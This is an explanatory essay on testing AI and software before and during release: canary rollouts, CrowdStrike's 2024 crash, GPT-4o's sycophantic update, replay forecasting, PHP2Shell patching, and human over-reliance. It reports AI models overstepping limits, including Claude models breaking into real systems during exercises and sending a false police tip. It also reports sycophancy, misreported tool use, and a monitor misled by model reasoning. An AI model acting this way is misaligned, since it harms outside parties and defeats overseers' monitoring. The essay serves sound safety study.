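When the new version is worse, real people experience the failures that reveal it. In the example with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, users of the new version suffer about 24 extra failures before the comparison ends. An immediate full release would have caused 2,350 extra failures in the same time, but a rehearsal would have caused none. Users in a canary release also often don't know they are in one. Few people would object when a web page fails to load, but if each failure is a wrong dose, nobody should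 wait for 24 extra ones to reach statistical significance. A hospital would need a rule that stops the release after a single serious error, and it should already have looked for such errors in a simulator.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Staging works best against failures that are immediate and obvious, such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike is a security company whose program Falcon watches computers for signs of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a Falcon configuration update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of devices around the world.

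Falcon uses AI, but this update contained ordinary detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a new type of rule that the company introduced in February. The definition of that type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard for the 21st input, because Falcon didn't need to check an input that could have any value. One of the new rules in July required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

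CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule with 12 automated cases and a stress test, and had then sent several such rules to customers without trouble. Those rules did not expose the fault because every one of them had a wildcard in the 21st place. A separate program that checked new rules also missed the fault, because it was built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs.

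If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to 1,000 computers, it would probably have noticed the problem without statistical analysis. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of the kind of activity the rules covered, and a crashed computer stops reporting. The company concluded that it should release every such update in stages. It now puts new rules through canary testing and then sends them to successively wider groups of computers, waiting after each step. Customers can choose when and where to accept them.

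A staged release of the Falcon program itself would not have found the fault, because the fault had no effect until a rule used the 21st input. CrowdStrike tested the program much more heavily than the rules, which it treated as configuration data that it could change quickly to keep up with attackers. Organizations that use AI may be tempted to make the same distinction. A hospital might carefully release a new model in stages and then change the model's written instructions for every ward at once, although new instructions can alter the advice as much as a new model can.

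Rollback was also of limited use by then, because a crashed computer may be unable to download a correction. On July 29, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried an update on a small group first, and the result helped persuade it to release a faulty model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

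OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. In the A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

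The A/B test relied on measurements that flattery can improve, such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward when training the update, and believes this helped weaken the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. So the same kind of feedback contributed to the fault and then counted in the update's favor. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model.

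Ratings also come soon after an answer, while the harm may come much later. A person may enjoy hearing that a reckless business plan is brilliant and lose their savings months later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

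OpenAI saw that something was wrong within two days of the launch. One possible reason is that many more people could complain than during testing. If one user in 10,000 reported the problem, a test with 50,000 users would produce five messages, which are easy to dismiss, while 500 million users would produce 50,000. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage quickly. The next day, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

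Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' concerns. OpenAI also calls the launch "the wrong call". But blocking a release whenever any tester feels uneasy might stop many good updates, and OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. A developer could instead respond to a vague warning by running a specific test. In this case, testers could have given the old and new versions the same 200 foolish plans and counted how many each version praised.

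OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers can describe problems that ratings don't capture, though people who sign up for early versions may be more enthusiastic about them than other users.

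### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has since begun to check how a new model behaves in ordinary conversations before releasing it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how researchers take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. An AI grader then counts how many replies show each kind of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. This method is much like a silent trial on past cases.

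In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a misbehavior that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been 15 or 7. When a misbehavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7.

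Replay did less well when compared with assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed a lot, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. An organization could reasonably use replay to look for warning signs, but a reassuring forecast deserves less confidence.

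In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast a reassuring 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay software had matched the live service, the misbehavior rates would have matched too. Most of the largest errors came more from differences between the two, which engineers can reduce, than from changes in what users asked.

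Replay can also find kinds of misbehavior that nobody was looking for. The researchers went back to GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, and a fairly common one.

The method shares the weaknesses of canary releases. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, if the grader had checked for it, but would not have shown how weeks of flattery affect a person.

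Replaying recorded sessions stops working for AI agents, as it does for recorded flights, once the new system acts differently from the old one. OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the software tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% for a less informed simulator. In these tests, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI learned this without giving the new agent access to live systems.

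Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use public ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent tester could still use WildChat to detect large differences between models.

### Opening a model to selected users

Conversations with earlier models contain few attempts to use abilities that only the new model has. Developers of the most capable models can learn about such attempts by giving a limited group access first.

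OpenAI tried an early form of staging in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. It reported no strong evidence of misuse by the last release. But a harm that only the largest version could cause would not have shown up earlier. People could also download and keep each version, so OpenAI could not have rolled any of them back.

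In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected users first, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access if something goes wrong. It can also learn how the model performs on real work and which of its abilities are dangerous. If the model is good at finding security flaws, defenders get time to repair their software before attackers have it.

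A release to users the company picks is a worse guide than a canary release to how the model will do with everyone else. The chosen users are likely to be more skilled and better supported than the average customer, and the company tries to exclude anyone who would misuse the model. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious crime with it. There would probably be none among 5,000 carefully chosen users, so a trial without such an attempt would not show that wider release is safe.

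Most public evidence from staged releases concerns what the models can do. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while access was still restricted. Claude Mythos was one of the tools used to scan PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) mentions that scan, but credits later reports from OpenAI and the security companies Calif and Wiz with making the full danger of one flaw clear. Outsiders can't learn from the ranking or the scan how often either model misled its users, or whether those users noticed.

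### When waiting is dangerous

Most people keep using the old version while a new one goes through its stages. This is sensible only if the old version is safe enough to keep using. In October 2026 the old version of PHP was not, because two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

A PHP developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, making servers easier to crash or requiring changes to many extensions written by others. No one knew a practical way to exploit the flaw, and the team feared choosing the wrong repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif's report showed that attackers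 could exploit it. The repair then became the foundation's top priority.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a staged release in which the largest web hosts were to get the security fixes before the public release on October 21. This protected many servers early and kept the details from attackers. A normal canary release would have been a bad choice, because anyone can compare the published fix with the old code to find the hole. Servers that had not yet been updated would then have been in more danger than before.

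On October 20, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quoted the PHP team as saying it would release early if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. Identifiers for the two flaws had begun to circulate online that day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on October 17. An early-release condition like this helps only if whoever sees the first attack tells the people who can act on it.

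In *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, advised organizations to install the fixes as soon as they appeared, or to consider cutting vulnerable applications off from the internet until they could. Some European governments took websites offline (Stanciuc, *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, 2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and how to tell if the fix had arrived. They could have practiced an emergency update beforehand.

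Whittaker reports no initial wave of mass hacking, although many servers remained unpatched. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of known break-ins, because the early fixes and the closed websites may have kept that number low. Whittaker also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit.

Even an urgent fix can have a very short first stage. Suppose an organization has 10,000 servers, and attackers take over 1% of the unpatched ones each day. If the organization spreads the fix evenly over ten days, about half the servers are unpatched on average, and it loses roughly 500. If it tries the fix on 100 servers for an hour and then patches the rest at once, it loses about four during the delay. An hour is long enough to catch an immediate crash like the one CrowdStrike's update caused. Similarly, if a dosing adviser has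 started to recommend dangerous doses, leaving 99% of patients with the faulty version for two days to collect statistics on its replacement would be worse than switching the adviser off.

Urgency also depends on the flaw. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the PHP Foundation left the third flaw for a routine release because attackers could use it only with "a very unlikely combination" of settings. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had to release another repair in November because one of its PHP2Shell fixes was incomplete. A longer canary release would probably not have revealed the incomplete fix, because a server running it can handle every ordinary request correctly. The remaining hole shows only when an attacker or an auditor looks for it.

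## What if the AI can tell a test from live use, or confuses the two?

MCAS, the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes, responded to a sensor reading the same way in a simulator as in the air, and could not determine whether the flight was real. A programmer can write software that detects a test and changes its behavior, but an inspector can find that rule in the code. Large language models present a largely new problem. A model may infer from an odd name or a one-page website that someone is testing it, and no written rule determines what it does next.

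Evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, can distort a rehearsal. A model may behave better because it suspects that someone is grading it, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. It can also mistake live systems for part of a test, as happened in 2026 when AI models broke into the computers of real organizations during cybersecurity exercises.

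### How to measure evaluation awareness

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated these break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. The investigators used several methods to check whether the model had recognized its real situation, and testers can use the same methods to check whether a model recognizes a test.

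The simplest way to check whether a model thinks it is in a test or in live use is to read the reasoning it writes between actions. Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. For 72% of actions, its reasoning described the results as part of a simulation, and for 27% it did not address the question. But models do not always write down everything that influences them.

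Investigators can also pause a copy of the session and ask the model about its situation. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. The wording of questions mattered too. In an ordinary test, a pointed question may also suggest the idea of a test to a model that had not considered it.

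Researchers can check such answers with interpretability tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These tools gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but they can produce false explanations. Researchers can also alter the internal activity that represents being in a test and see whether the model acts differently.

A model that often identifies tests correctly may still be unable to tell them from live use. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 tests as tests, but also labels 90 of 100 live sessions as tests. It cannot tell the two apart, yet in an evaluation made up entirely of tests it would score 90%, the same as a model that labels 90 of the tests and only 10 of the live sessions as tests.

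During the incident, Mythos 5 resembled the first model. But when the investigators showed separate copies of it the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. The model could therefore recognize the real internet, but it mostly failed to do so in the middle of a long task. Testing it only on short excerpts would have overstated how well it recognizes real systems while working.

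### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

A model may recognize a test and still act as it would in live use. Investigators can check this by changing only the cues that suggest whether the setting is real, rerunning the model from the same point, and comparing its actions.

Anthropic reran the exercise from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When the investigators added signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet clearly changed what the model did. It then never tried to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

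So Mythos 5's stated view of its surroundings could change a great deal without changing its actions. A weakness of the reruns is that each began partway through a session, so the model's earlier steps may have encouraged it to continue.

Anthropic also built complete simulations of a similar exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the computers as real but described the people or companies the model encountered as bots or actors.

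This pattern could mean that the models did harm because they thought the setting was fake, or that they called it fake to justify something they were already inclined to do. These explanations are hard to separate in the simulations because the setting really was fake. The percentages are also poor estimates of live behavior, since the program running the simulations tried to provoke misbehavior.

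The effect on a rehearsal's results depends on how often the model recognizes the test and how much this changes its behavior:

measured rate = (share of sessions it takes for tests × misbehavior rate in those) + (share it takes for live use × misbehavior rate in those)

A rehearsal can make a model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 1% of sessions it thinks are tests and 10% of sessions it thinks are live, and it recognizes 90% of tests, the misbehavior rate in rehearsal will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If it also mistakes 10% of live sessions for tests, the rate in live use will be 9.1%. If the two misbehavior rates were swapped, the rate would be 9.1% in rehearsal and only 1.9% in live use.

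### How far more realistic scenarios help

Testers can make scenarios more realistic so that models recognize fewer of them. In the first example, reducing recognition from 90% to 50% would raise the measured rate from 1.9% to 5.5%, still well below the live rate of 9.1%. If the sessions are otherwise alike, the two rates match when the model judges the same share of tests and live sessions to be tests, whatever that share is.

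OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, which another model could not tell from real ones, suggest that this can be done for some work. But that model only compared finished records. A model under test can explore its surroundings, and has more chances to notice a flaw as the session gets longer. The sessions in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5's included nearly 1,900 actions. To simulate sessions that long, testers would have to keep thousands of details consistent.

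Anthropic admits that its simulations may be recognizable as simulations, for example when a message supposedly from a person reads as if a language model wrote it. It expects the problem to grow, because future models may take actions too sophisticated to simulate realistically. Testers also have to think of the right scenario. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

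Making tests more realistic can improve the measurement, but it can also make a model more likely to mistake live use for a test. Cybersecurity exercises include realistic details, so a model that finds a convincing company website can reasonably suspect that the site is part of the exercise. Many of Claude's training tasks are also simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain.

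Suppose 99% of the sessions a model has experienced were simulated, and it now sees a sign that appears in every live session but in only 5% of simulated ones. In 10,000 sessions, it would see this sign in 100 live sessions and 495 simulated ones. Even a model that reasoned perfectly would put the chance that the session is live at only about 17%. If it attacked a company because the session was probably simulated, it would be taking a 17% chance of attacking a real one, which is far too high. A safe model would have to hold back whenever live use is a serious possibility, even if a test is more likely.

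### Real systems treated as part of the exercise

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, all in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

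| Model | How its reasoning described the real target | Consequences | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Malicious package ran on 15 outside systems; the model entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the internet, until late in the session | Break-in at one company | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
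| Claude Opus 4.7 (four sessions) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Theft of user data and, in the session studied most closely, deletion of a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Break-in at an outside organization; the model read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |

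Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the problem as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. This was a natural reading, because the models had received false information. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

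By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and reckless pursuit of the task. When investigators paused copies of Mythos 5's session shortly after the model had committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects up to 88% of the time. By the time the model published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though it had more evidence that it was on the real internet.

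The July account had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three it covered, stopped once it recognized a real target. Later reruns from that moment suggest that this was mostly luck, since the same model backed off in only about 5.5% of them. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14%, the highest rate of any model tested.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning correctly described the company as real, but it assumed that it had permission to attack because the company was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model went on to access the company's systems, from 69% of reruns to about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and the remaining access was mostly reading without changing anything.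 A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The stop command failed, again because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outside system. A rehearsal needs a working way for the AI to stop, especially if the task may be impossible.

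These are only four incidents, and the percentages come from reruns designed by Anthropic and graded mostly by language models. In every case, the model pursued only the task it had been given and did not try to hide what it was doing. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that AI agents had hacked outsiders.

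### Exercises on real websites

A model can also do harm when testers deliberately connect it to live systems. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions online, but the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers further cases, some on U.S. government websites. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that these cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins and had minimal impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were what Anthropic calls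 "persistence", in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

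Much of the fault lies with the design of the test. Its organizers used the live web for practice, and their list of forbidden actions missed an obvious one. A simulated police page would have revealed the same behavior without involving a real murder case. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This is safer, but it makes the tests less realistic, and models may recognize them more easily.

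### Keeping a rehearsal apart from live systems

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to have the model search for ways out under close human supervision. A hospital testing an AI agent that orders drugs could similarly have staff send an order for an invented patient before each session and confirm that it never reaches the real pharmacy.

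Even a correctly sealed environment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An organization therefore needs a second barrier. For example, the hospital's pharmacy could refuse every order from the agent's account during the rehearsal.

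Anthropic also recommends stating limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If a configuration error makes the fact false, the model may conclude that whatever it has reached must be simulated, but the instruction still applies. However, instructions can become less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when investigators reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Reminding the model just before risky actions would probably help, but a barrier that blocks them whatever the model concludes is better.

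Exercise data can also leak into live systems. In November 1979, data from an exercise appeared on live warning displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Anyone relying on those displays could have mistaken the exercise for a real attack. Organizers should label every exercise record and set live systems to reject anything with that label. A label the AI can see would reveal the test, so organizers can put the label in a part of the message that live systems check but the AI under test never receives.

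Monitoring is another safeguard, but the AI's own account of its situation can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the AI's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

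Removing the model's reasoning from what the monitor sees does not always help. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model's reasoning mentioned it. An organization could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and stop the session if either raises an alarm. It also needs a check that does not depend on judging what is real, such as cutting off the session as soon as the environment connects to any outside address. Anthropic has since built monitors that respond to a model unexpectedly gaining internet access by blocking the action, ending the task and alerting a person.

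The organizations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found the first three incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review about 141,000 old sessions. That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious, which is reassuring about faults of the same kind. But a person reading day and night, at one minute per record, would have needed more than 17 years to check those 9.2 million, so the result depends heavily on Claude's judgment of what other copies of Claude had done.

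## Do people rely on AI in rehearsal as they do in live work?

People usually know when they are in a rehearsal, whereas an AI model has to work out from clues whether it is being tested. A doctor in a simulator can see that the patient is a mannequin, and may check the AI's advice more carefully than on an ordinary shift, or less. A rehearsal can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much people will rely on the AI, even if the AI behaves exactly as it would in live use.

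The most direct check would be to measure how the same operators rely on the same AI in rehearsal and later in live work. Nobody seems to have published such a study, which is the main gap in the evidence. One obstacle is that the usual measures of reliance require a record of the operator's judgment before they see the advice, and live systems rarely keep one. Another is that a good AI gives each operator few wrong answers to reject. Even in experiments, the AI is often simulated, as it was in about a third of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

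### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Researchers have compared test and live performance for radiologists reading mammograms without AI. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance had varied less from one radiologist to another. A laboratory test can therefore underestimate how well professionals perform in live work.

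In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) examined whether the radiologists who do best on a test also do best in practice. They gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with their clinical records. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the test and the clinical records put the radiologists in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. For finding cancers, the correlation was 0.46 (plausible range 0.16 to 0.69) on sets with 15 cancers that were harder to detect, and close to zero on sets with 30 cancers.

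Chance explains part of this weak match. A radiologist who finds 80% of cancers could easily score 70% or 90% on a set with only 15 cancers. Chance affects scores less on a set with 30 cancers, so that set should have predicted practice better, but it did worse. The reason may be that more than a quarter of its images showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. A hospital that used a similar rehearsal to decide which doctors could work with an AI unsupervised might choose the wrong ones.

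### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes, a loss of ability to tell targets from other objects (sensitivity) and a demand for stronger evidence before reporting a target (the criterion):

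sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion rose sharply when targets were rare, but sensitivity did not change consistently.

Suppose an operator's sensitivity (d′) to wrong AI advice is 2.5. With a low criterion for objecting, the operator catches 93% of wrong recommendations but also objects to about 15% of right ones. With a higher criterion, the operator catches 70% and objects to only about 2.4% of right ones. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, raising the criterion lets through 30 errors instead of 7 but cuts needless objections from about 1,500 to 240. That is sensible if all mistakes are equally serious, but dangerous if a missed error can kill someone.

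If a third of the advice in a rehearsal is wrong, operators will therefore tend to look better at catching errors than they will be in live work. Experience may not prevent this, because Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

The laboratory figures probably exaggerate the effect, however. It was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens on a ward. Smaller studies also reported more extreme results, possibly because weaker findings went unpublished. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people start to count borderline cases as targets when targets become rare, which is the opposite effect. Nearly all this research concerns finding objects in pictures, which is a different task from spotting a wrong dose, so the 7% and 30% figures can't be assumed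 to apply to a dosing adviser.

Attention may also drift when nothing happens for a long time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of the images contained a target. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Operators have little time to get bored in an exercise with a dozen eventful cases.

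### Observers, trick cases and fatigue

Being watched probably makes operators more careful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, although they still missed more targets when targets were rare. A rehearsal with researchers in the room may therefore understate over-reliance on AI. It could instead overstate it if the observer is a commander who wants the unit to use its new AI.

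Operators who expect trick cases may reject too much. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists read 200 mammograms in a laboratory with no limit on recalls. They recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women for further tests, compared with about 10% at a first screening in ordinary Australian practice. The researchers suggest that the radiologists expected more cancers than usual and knew that no woman would be recalled. The radiologists also lacked the patients' histories and earlier images, which could have made them more cautious. If operators were similarly suspicious of an AI adviser, rehearsal would understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance.

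But the bias toward recalling more women in tests is not reliable enough to correct for. In Miglioretti and colleagues' test sets, radiologists wrongly recalled 31% to 38% of the women without cancer, while the clinics that first read the same images had recalled 38% to 53%. Most of the original readers were different people, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the test made radiologists recall more women.

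Fatigue and competing work are harder to reproduce. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analyzed 2.9 million mammogram readings in Norway and found that radiologists raised both correct and false alarms less often further into a batch. If operators also object to an AI less often late in a shift, more of its errors will get through. In the Imperial College simulation, each doctor had only six patients, far too few to detect such a change.

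### Stakes and staged emergencies

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found signs that people check an AI's advice less carefully when there are real consequences, contrary to Johnson's expectation. Fifty-two people recruited online diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if they did badly. Johnson told the other group that it was life-threatening, put £4.50 at risk and set a stricter target for accuracy.

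The group with more at stake took longer to decide with the AI but made mistakes more often when the AI was wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the typical participant in the higher-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group, though the difference could be due to chance. The median trust rating was 3.38 in both groups. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may doubt their own judgment and defer to the AI.

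If doctors react the same way, a rehearsal without consequences will understate how much they over-rely on AI in live work. But a stake of a few pounds is a poor proxy for a patient's life, and a doctor who is personally responsible for a mistake may be less willing to defer to the AI than an online participant.

A more physical experiment also found more reliance than expected. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a room, but guided half of them badly. Minutes later, artificial smoke appeared, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had just guided badly. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*) that the team "didn’t expect 100 percent of people would". In the group's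 earlier virtual experiments, people had tended to lose trust in a robot after it made a mistake.

An organization that had run only the virtual version would have expected people to abandon a faulty robot. The smoke and alarm may have left them less time to think, or made the robot seem like an authority. All of the people who had seen the robot fail still followed it, but there were only about 13 of them, so the true share could be as low as about 79%. The participants also knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into danger. In a real fire, they might have been more skeptical or more willing to follow.

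In Bean and colleagues' experiment, medical chatbots did far worse with human users than alone. These users were also acting, since they worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves. Real patients might do better because they can feel their symptoms and have a reason to persist, or worse because they are frightened. The experiment needs repeating with current models, which may be better at asking for missing details, and with people who are seeking care.

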